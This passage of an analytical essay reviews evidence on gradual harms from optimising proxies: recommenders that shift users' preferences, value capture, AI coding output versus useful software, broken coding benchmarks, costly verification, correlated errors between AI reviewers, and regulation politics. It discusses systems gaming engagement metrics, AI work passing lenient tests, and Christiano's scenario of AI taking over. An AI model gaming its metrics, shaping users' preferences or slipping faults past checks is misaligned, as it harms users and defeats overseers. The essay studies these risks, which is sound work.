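| Current step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole sequence, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned over the whole sequence did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, and worst when judged by the ones users had at the start. A company that tracks only engagement would see only the first result, and would choose that recommender. The recommender that considered only the current step also changed users' preferences, though less, so planning wasn't necessary for the effect.

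The simulation shows that the incentive is coherent, but gives little evidence of how strong it is in practice. Carroll and colleagues built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they write that nobody has yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users. Experiments so far have not tested Russell's claim directly. A direct test would check whether people's clicks become more predictable after months on a feed of this kind than those of similar people on a random or chronological feed.

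### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues asked whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

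The ranked tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 each, and they made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Experiments inside Twitter had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

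This is a gap between a proxy and its underlying good, and it can exist without any change in people's values. If anything, it suggests that people's clicking habits had not changed their considered wishes, since they could still say they didn't want the tweets that held their attention. But Milli and colleagues looked at each feed at one moment, so they could not see whether those wishes were changing. Their participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

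The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Stated wishes are another proxy measure, and a feed that optimised for them might leave people more comfortable and less exposed to disagreement. Milli and colleagues avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, although they had only about twenty tweets per person to work with.

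### Switching the ranking off and on

If ranking had been changing people's politics, one might expect some of the change to fade when the ranking stopped. Academics working with Meta tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They moved some consenting users to feeds that showed the newest posts first and followed them for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

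The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. It also reduced the time they spent. According to a release on Scimex, participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less time. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, opinions on issues, or affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people in the other party.

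Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes two companion experiments. In one, researchers removed reshared posts, and in the other they cut posts from like-minded sources by a third. Neither measurably changed polarisation.

These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking strongly affects people's politics. They are less informative about slow changes. The participants had already used ranked feeds, possibly for years, and three months without one may not undo any effects. And as Milli and colleagues point out, everyone else stayed on the ranked feed. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, people with chronological feeds will read those posts too.

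In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided the first difficulty by switching the ranking on for some people as well as off for others. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed, to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

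People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

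Switching the ranking off may have done so little because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations, and it favoured conservative content. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have responded differently from those who hadn't, in ways the researchers could not observe.

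Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a change in values, because people changed their view of which problems matter most. But it isn't clear that they came to value anything new. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because they now believe there is more of it, while caring about safety as much as before. The political tilt may also have little to do with clicks. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, though the tilt existed before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes the company's own experiment on about two million users, which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. The experiment found no evidence that the algorithm amplified extreme groups, which does not fit well with Russell's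 account.

A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about their political opponents. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of unaltered feeds, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and adding extra flagged posts to others'.

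The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024) reports that, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. It compares this to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison makes a small change sound large, and the margins of error run from almost nothing to over 4 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the change may not have lasted. The effect on anger appeared while people were scrolling but had gone by that survey.

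Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed about 91 per cent of one narrow kind of post, a much more concentrated change than replacing one whole feed with another. That may be why they could shift feelings that Gauthier and colleagues could not. The extension also had no measurable effect on how long people used X or how often they reposted, and flagged posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. So platforms could perhaps show far fewer of them without losing users, much as Facebook apparently lost nothing when it stopped rewarding anger. Meta lost much more when it made feeds fully chronological. Competition would make it hard for a company to give up ranking altogether, but it doesn't explain why a company would refuse a change that has so little effect on use.

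### Value capture without any AI

People can also change what they care about when no algorithm is predicting their behaviour. Suppose someone buys a step counter to become healthier, which to them means sleeping well, swimming with friends and having energy for their children. A year later they have given up swimming, which the counter doesn't measure, and they spend their evenings walking round a car park to reach 10,000 steps.

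The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a person or group replaces richer values with a simplified metric. In his paper *Value Capture* (2024), it begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing. That person enters a setting, often an institution, that presents a simpler, usually numerical version of those values, and this version takes over their practical reasoning.

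Nguyen thinks metrics attract people because they are clear. You can see at once from a number how well you are doing and how you compare with strangers, and a number is easy to defend to a boss. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scoring is so enjoyable in games but so damaging at work. A chess player adopts an artificial goal for an evening, enjoys the struggle and then drops the goal. People can't so easily drop an institution's metric, because their pay or admission may depend on it, and they usually had no say in choosing it. Institutions often want a figure that distant managers can use to compare thousands of people, so the figure has to leave out whatever is particular to each person.

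According to Nguyen, people lose both the fit between their values and their own lives and the habit of working out what to value. One of his examples is a magazine's ranking of American law schools. Without a ranking, an applicant has to ask what a legal education is for, and whether a school that trains public defenders would suit them better than one that sends graduates to corporate firms. A ranking puts all schools in the same order for everyone, so an applicant who simply wants the best school may never ask these questions.

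Unlike Goodhart's law, value capture could prevent people from correcting the problem even if they had all the evidence, because they no longer want what is missing. A hiring committee that counts publications but still wants good research can notice that it keeps appointing dull people, whereas one that has come to regard a long list of publications as good research will see nothing wrong.

Like and follower counts can change what people want from posting on social media. Someone joins to discuss ideas with a few friends, sees which remarks get the most likes, and eventually cares mainly about writing similar ones. This could happen even if the platform had no long-term reward or model of anyone's preferences, as long as it displayed the counts. The feed experiments would not have detected this change, since they mostly measured political attitudes.

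Nguyen relies on examples and philosophical argument, which don't show how common value capture is. Many people pursue a metric without believing in it. The New York police officer who secretly taped meetings about arrest quotas was under heavy pressure to meet those quotas, but he plainly had not adopted them as his values.

### When a change in values is a loss

Metrics can also help people see what they value. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in value capture, but points out that a proxy distorts values by definition and may still be worth using when the true values are too complicated to measure. A parent who records their working hours may discover that they see their children much less than they had thought, and rearrange the week to act on a value they already had. One way to distinguish this from value capture is to check whether people stop following a metric when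 it misleads them. George Dantzig, who wanted to lose weight, gave up on his computer's menus when they became absurd, whereas a captured dieter would have kept following them.

Changed values are not always worse, either. People often gain new tastes and convictions from books, friends and arguments, and are later grateful for them. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static. But a fair standard for judging a change is hard to find. Someone judging by their old values will see almost any change as a loss, while someone who has been successfully manipulated may see an improvement, because they are judging by their new values. Carroll and colleagues' random feed is a rough attempt at a neutral standard, but people don't normally form their values from random information.

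Conservatives may welcome the shift on X and liberals may not, and their reactions would probably reverse if an equal shift went to the left. Both could object that users didn't know what was influencing them. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of participants reported no noticeable effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. A reordered feed is harder to argue with than a newspaper column if you don't know that someone has reordered it.

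A change in values would also have to be large and permanent to contribute to an existential catastrophe. The shifts in these experiments were small and were measured after a few months at most. Shulman expects that people with well-aligned AI would undo click-driven manipulation, but this depends on enough of them still objecting to it. Many people object now. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify hostile and emotionally charged posts but shouldn't.

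## Software output and useful software

Facebook could count the comments under a post but not tell whether the argument benefited anyone. Software managers can similarly count the code a team produces, but its value depends on whether it works, whether anyone uses it and how much trouble it causes later. Programmers were among the first to use AI on a large scale, so if AI is widening the gap between measured output and real value, software is a good place to look for evidence.

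### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. Engineers decide how to divide their work, so they could have met the target by splitting each change in two.

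*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't explain all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

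The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Splitting changes would have made pull requests smaller, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose as each developer started to use AI and then used it more. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. New York's police commanders could not easily meet their target honestly, whereas AI made real output easier for the developers to produce and so gave them less reason to fake it.

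However, these checks show only that the increase in code developers wrote was real. The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But someone has to notice a fault in a change before reversing it, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent.

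Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than new features. He and his colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. The company's chosen metric recorded the faster output but did not measure the change in who was reading the code.

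Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, a person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, much the same as before coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

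### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at stages closer to the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

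| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. A manager who counted lines of code would greatly overestimate how much more software the team was shipping.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review changes and prepare a release, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that code and human effort are strong complements. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where x is the amount of code and h is human effort,

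output = ((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. On this account, the extra code needn't be bad, but much of it is waiting for people who have no time to deal with it.

The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

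This could mean that many of the extra apps aren't worth having, but there are innocent explanations too:

- People take time to discover and adopt new apps.
- People have limited time for apps, so they may use better ones without using more of them.
- Much valuable software never reaches a marketplace. A company may write a program for its own accounts department, or a developer may fix a security flaw in an existing product.

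Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish low quality from slow discovery, and they don't cover software that companies build for internal use. Their results are good evidence that code is a poor measure of useful software, but they show no decline in useful software. This matters for Christiano's argument because over-optimisation requires the underlying good to fall. Here, useful software increased slightly or at worst stayed flat, while code output rose sharply.

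Some people doubt that AI speeds up programmers, because an early-2025 trial by METR found that it slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR (2026) now thinks a speed-up is likely, but considers its newer data unreliable because many developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those developers may be the ones AI helps most.

### What a passed test can miss

Companies can't ask a senior engineer to read everything, so they rely on automated tests. AI developers also use automated tests to compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests.

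These tests can fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem and still fail by choosing another name.

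That percentage covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones its model found hardest. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500 in the benchmark. An audit of failures will turn up tests that are too strict, since a test that is too lenient produces a pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which raises scores without any improvement in skill.

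OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but these flaws make it hard to know whether that rise overstates or understates the real improvement, or by how much.

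For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written solutions that the projects had merged. Some rejections concerned style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

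The newest model in the experiment dates from 2025, and the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do. The result is still strong evidence against reading a test score as the share of real problems a model can solve.

METR's maintainers also reviewed solutions that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, but OpenAI studied problems that a strong model kept failing, where a bad test is a likely cause. METR's sample also included solutions from weaker models, which often fail because their code is wrong.

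### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, extends this problem to the whole economy. Their model compares what it costs to have AI do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. In its simplest form, the two costs are

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. For checking, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long an error takes to appear. A compiler reveals some mistakes within milliseconds, whereas a bad business strategy may take years to fail. Firms automate a task when AI is cheaper than human labour, and they can check it when the cost is within their verification budget.

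More computing power makes automation cheaper but does not affect the second formula. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI agents can carry out minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can do 80 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 30 percentage points. But if only 40 of the 50 checkable tasks are among the 80, agents can do 40 tasks that nobody can afford to check.

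AI may also reduce the number of people who can check its work. Junior staff learn by doing routine tasks, and if AI takes over those tasks, fewer of them will become experienced reviewers. The paper cites a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't measure loss of expertise.

Firms that deploy unchecked work keep the profits, while other people bear much of the cost of failures. This could produce a "hollow economy", in which recorded output is high but people benefit little. In an invented example, a firm has AI do 100 tasks at $1 each, and a human check costs $20 per task. Of the 100 results, 95 pass a visible test and sell for $30 each, but only 70 of those are correct. Buyers get $30 of value from a correct result and nothing from a faulty one. Each of the 25 hidden failures later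 costs other people $100.

| | Sell everything that passes | Check all 100, sell the 70 good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,850 | $2,100 |
| Cost of running the AI | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $2,000 |
| Firm's profit | $2,750 | $0 |
| Buyers' loss on faulty work | $750 | $0 |
| Harm to other people | $2,500 | $0 |
| Net gain to society | −$500 | $0 |

The firm earns $2,750 by selling unchecked work, without lying to anyone about the test. This leaves society $500 worse off, yet the firm's recorded sales are higher than they would be if it checked the work.

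Cheaper checking wouldn't be enough to change the firm's choice. Even if checks were free, the firm would earn $2,000 by selling only good work and $2,750 by selling everything that passes. Making it pay for the harm to others would cut the larger profit to $250, but it would still earn more than by paying $20 per check, which would leave it breaking even. Checking would become the better choice only if the firm also had to refund its buyers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules and insurance for this reason, along with better tools for tracing what agents did. But a court can make a firm pay only for a failure that someone has discovered and traced back to it.

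Unlike this example, the formal model counts only verified AI labour as productive, so the 70 correct results would add nothing to output unless somebody had checked them. At He and colleagues' company, developers merged many changes that no person had reviewed, and most of those changes presumably worked. The model also isn't estimated from data, so it explains how a hollow economy could arise but doesn't show that one is developing.

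The paper predicts that hidden faults will build up until a sudden shock exposes them, and cites the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices briefly collapsed, as a small precedent. A crash does damage, but people can see from it that something is wrong. In Christiano's scenario, where the decline is gradual, they may never get such a clear warning.

### Whether checking will stay expensive

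The model depends on human checking staying slow and costly while AI gets cheaper. The paper allows for exceptions such as mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how an AI system found them.

For the remaining work, the company's experience so far supports the assumption. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to merge after their first human review. The company kept up by having work bypass human review rather than by helping reviewers work faster, as one would expect if checking is the bottleneck.

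Training more experts might not make checking cheaper either. In the basic formula, experience reduces the cost only if wages stay the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also considers the case where wages rise faster than experience. For example, an expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50 per cent more expensive.

AI itself could lower the cost. OpenAI, which audited the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, says that AI now makes it practical to find flaws that were previously too costly to look for. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents' review in 4.1 per cent. Such tests let bad work through, so an AI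 checker that overlooks them would make a codebase look safer than it is.

### Whether AI can check AI

A second AI system is useful as a checker if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 faults out of 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 4 faults will get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20 will. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are close to the second case, because they share training data and methods. It adds that a reviewer given only the code can't compare it with what the programmer was supposed to build. A written specification would make that comparison possible, but someone has to write it.

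There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If two models chose at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

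Models from different developers can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. But forecasting is an unusually hard test because nobody can look up the answer, whereas a code reviewer can run the program.

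Evidence also suggests that a separate checker helps. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from outside. A fresh reviewer, even one running the same model, may therefore catch mistakes that the original would leave uncorrected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* claims that AI checking creates false confidence. This is plausible, but the paper assumes a large penalty for shared errors rather than measuring one.

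Even a checker that misses many failures can be worth using. In the invented example, suppose an AI reviewer costs $1 per task, looks at the 95 results that passed the test and never rejects good work. If it catches just 7 of the 25 hidden failures, and the firm withholds those, society gains $105. Human reviewers checking the same results would catch all 25, but society would gain only $100 because their time costs much more. If each failure did $1,000 of harm instead of $100, the AI reviewer would have to catch 24 of the 25 for society to gain anything. A company can probably rely on imperfect AI review for a photo-editing app, but for software that controls a power grid it would need much better evidence that the reviewer doesn't share the programmer's blind spots.

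## AI-enabled abundance and the pressure to regulate

Liability rules could make firms pay for failures in work that nobody checked, but legislatures must first pass them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* suggests that passing them will get harder as AI makes people richer, because rising wealth makes it difficult to tell whether anything is wrong and countries that slow down fall behind. In his scenario, some people can fairly argue that the goals AI systems pursue are not much worse than those of company shareholders or corrupt officials. The AI systems also optimise for easily measured goals, including the appearance of prosperity, so the usual signs of national success would keep improving.

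Christiano expects voters to be dissatisfied and pushes for reform to be badly aimed. But abundance could still weaken the pressure to regulate in three ways. Comfortable voters might ask less of their governments, governments funded by AI might depend less on their citizens, and firms that profit from AI might use the money to fight regulation.

### Prosperity and the demand for rules

American environmental law is a strong counterexample to the idea that comfortable voters demand less regulation. Real income per person in the United States grew by roughly a third during the 1960s, and about 20 million people joined the first Earth Day in April 1970. Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. President Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its cost, and large majorities in both chambers overrode him.

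The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people who grow up with material security tend to take it for granted and give more weight to things like clean surroundings and a say in decisions. Downturns seem to have the opposite effect. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched online less often for "global warming". If this pattern holds, AI-driven abundance should increase demand for rules, provided that people feel secure.

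But the laws of the 1970s mostly dealt with pollution that people could see or smell. In 1969 an oil spill blackened the beaches at Santa Barbara, and the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire. Leaded petrol took much longer to regulate. Manufacturers began selling it in 1923, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the following year, but a government committee found no good reason to ban it. For the next four decades, industry paid for most of the research into its safety. The harm to the public, which included damage to children's intelligence, was so widespread that researchers had almost no unexposed people to use for comparison.

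In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The government began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. This case is closer to Christiano's scenario than the burning river, because people grew richer and drove more but couldn't perceive the damage. They didn't object because they lacked an independent measurement, not because they were too contented, and the government acted once they had one. But no laboratory test can show how much influence people have lost over their institutions.

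There may also be little time to regulate. Christiano told Shulman that AI might openly take over perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong, depending on how early that happened. Even a strong political response would then come too late if it took a decade.

### Oil states and their taxpayers

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare a future government funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from natural resources instead of taxes. They argue that if AI replaces most workers, governments will collect most of their revenue from AI capital and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

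The comparison relies on an old argument that taxation brings representation. A ruler who needs taxes has to get people to pay, and bargaining is often easier than force. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, using levies that he claimed did not require its consent, but had to recall it when he needed money for a war with Scotland. A ruler with oil can avoid this bargain by providing services without taxing anyone, and can also pay for a large police force.

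Kuwait shows both how this works and what its limits are. Before oil, the ruling family depended on taxes from pearl and trading merchants. In 1938 the merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. As the political scientist Jill Crystal describes in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf*, the merchants largely gave up politics when oil money arrived, in return for a share of it. Oil had weakened the merchants' bargaining power, but Kuwaitis still wanted a say in government. They elected a national assembly in 1963, which became one of the most assertive in the region. The emir suspended it in 2024.

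Researchers dispute whether evidence from many countries shows that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross analysed 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that weak institutions could explain both the autocracy and the dependence on oil, because a country with weak institutions may fail to develop other industries. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and generally did not find that countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. Some of their tests suggested a slight effect in the opposite direction.

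Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at the long history as a whole hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil, so it did little for the rulers of the countries where they drilled. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, and after that oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democratic. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who keeps the profit. AI profits currently go mainly to private companies, so the years before nationalisation may be the better comparison.

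Experiments have tested whether people care where public money comes from, with mixed results. In Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people led to think of their district's budget as their own taxes were more eager to monitor the government than people led to see it as a windfall. In six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded about as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes.

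There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but much less evidence that it undermines rich, established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Several of the countries likely to receive AI revenue first have similarly old institutions.

### How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Governments in rich countries now depend heavily on people's work. Personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

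maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. With an invented value of 0.5 for ε, the limit falls as follows:

| Share of income going to capital | Most that labour taxes could raise |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of GDP |
| 70% | 26% of GDP |
| 90% | 10% of GDP |

OECD governments collect about a third of GDP in taxes. If capital took 90 per cent of income, even the harshest labour taxes would fall far short of funding a government of that size.

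Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, which would take a percentage of what people spend on using AI models. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) Only final consumers would pay it, and the revenue would go to the country where they live, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to.

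A token tax might replace lost revenue, but it would do less to protect citizens' influence. A government that depended on it would benefit from every increase in AI use, so it would have a reason to oppose rules that slowed that growth. It would still need people as customers, but if they had lost their jobs and lived on government payments, it would mostly be taxing money it had handed out.

Like oil, AI could bring in a great deal of money from a few large firms with few employees. Unlike oilfields, though, digital assets can move abroad. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals can transfer them to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that feared losing its AI companies would have to bargain with their owners, much as Charles I had to bargain with Parliament. Representation might then pass from taxpayers to a handful of companies, unlike in a Gulf monarchy, where the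 state owns the oil.

AI could be worse than oil in one respect. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and serve in its army, and they can refuse. If AI also did that work, citizens would lose this leverage as well as the leverage they have as taxpayers. However, AI needs data centres, which need land, water, electricity and permits, often in places where residents can vote.

### The argument that visible progress brings regulation

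One optimistic argument from late 2023 is that society will regulate AI without much prompting. By then, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading scientists had publicly warned of extinction, even though AI was still fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy. Many stories about AI catastrophe assume instead that people will pay little attention until it is too late. On the optimistic view, as AI grows more capable over several years, people will see what it can do, researchers will demonstrate how it fails, and governments will listen to at least some of the experts. The accompanying forecast was a 60 to 90 per cent chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in its most powerful models.

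President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the early signs were less durable than they looked, though the forecast period has years left. The argument also has an important exception, because its author thought society might fail to deal with slow drift in the values of future AI systems. The author also worried more generally about badly designed rules.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions respond to visible crises and neglect slow structural problems. Each crisis also uses up money and expert staff that could have gone into prevention, so officials gradually lose the ability to deal with anything else. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions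 and aren't evidence about any real government. Still, the basic idea is plausible, and leaded petrol is a good example of it. If Sahoo is right, visible progress could lead to plenty of regulation that doesn't address gradual erosion.

### Public opinion in 2026

American polls from autumn 2026 show support for more AI regulation, even among satisfied users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. Most Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did most of AI's heaviest users and strongest supporters.

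Navigator is a progressive organisation that also advises on political messaging, but other pollsters got similar results. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The newspaper also spoke to a Republican who uses ChatGPT to plan trips and wanted both the government and the companies to be accountable.

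The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 50 per cent called it good for them personally. At least 7 per cent must have held both views, and the overlap may be much larger, so people who benefit from AI can still think it harms others.

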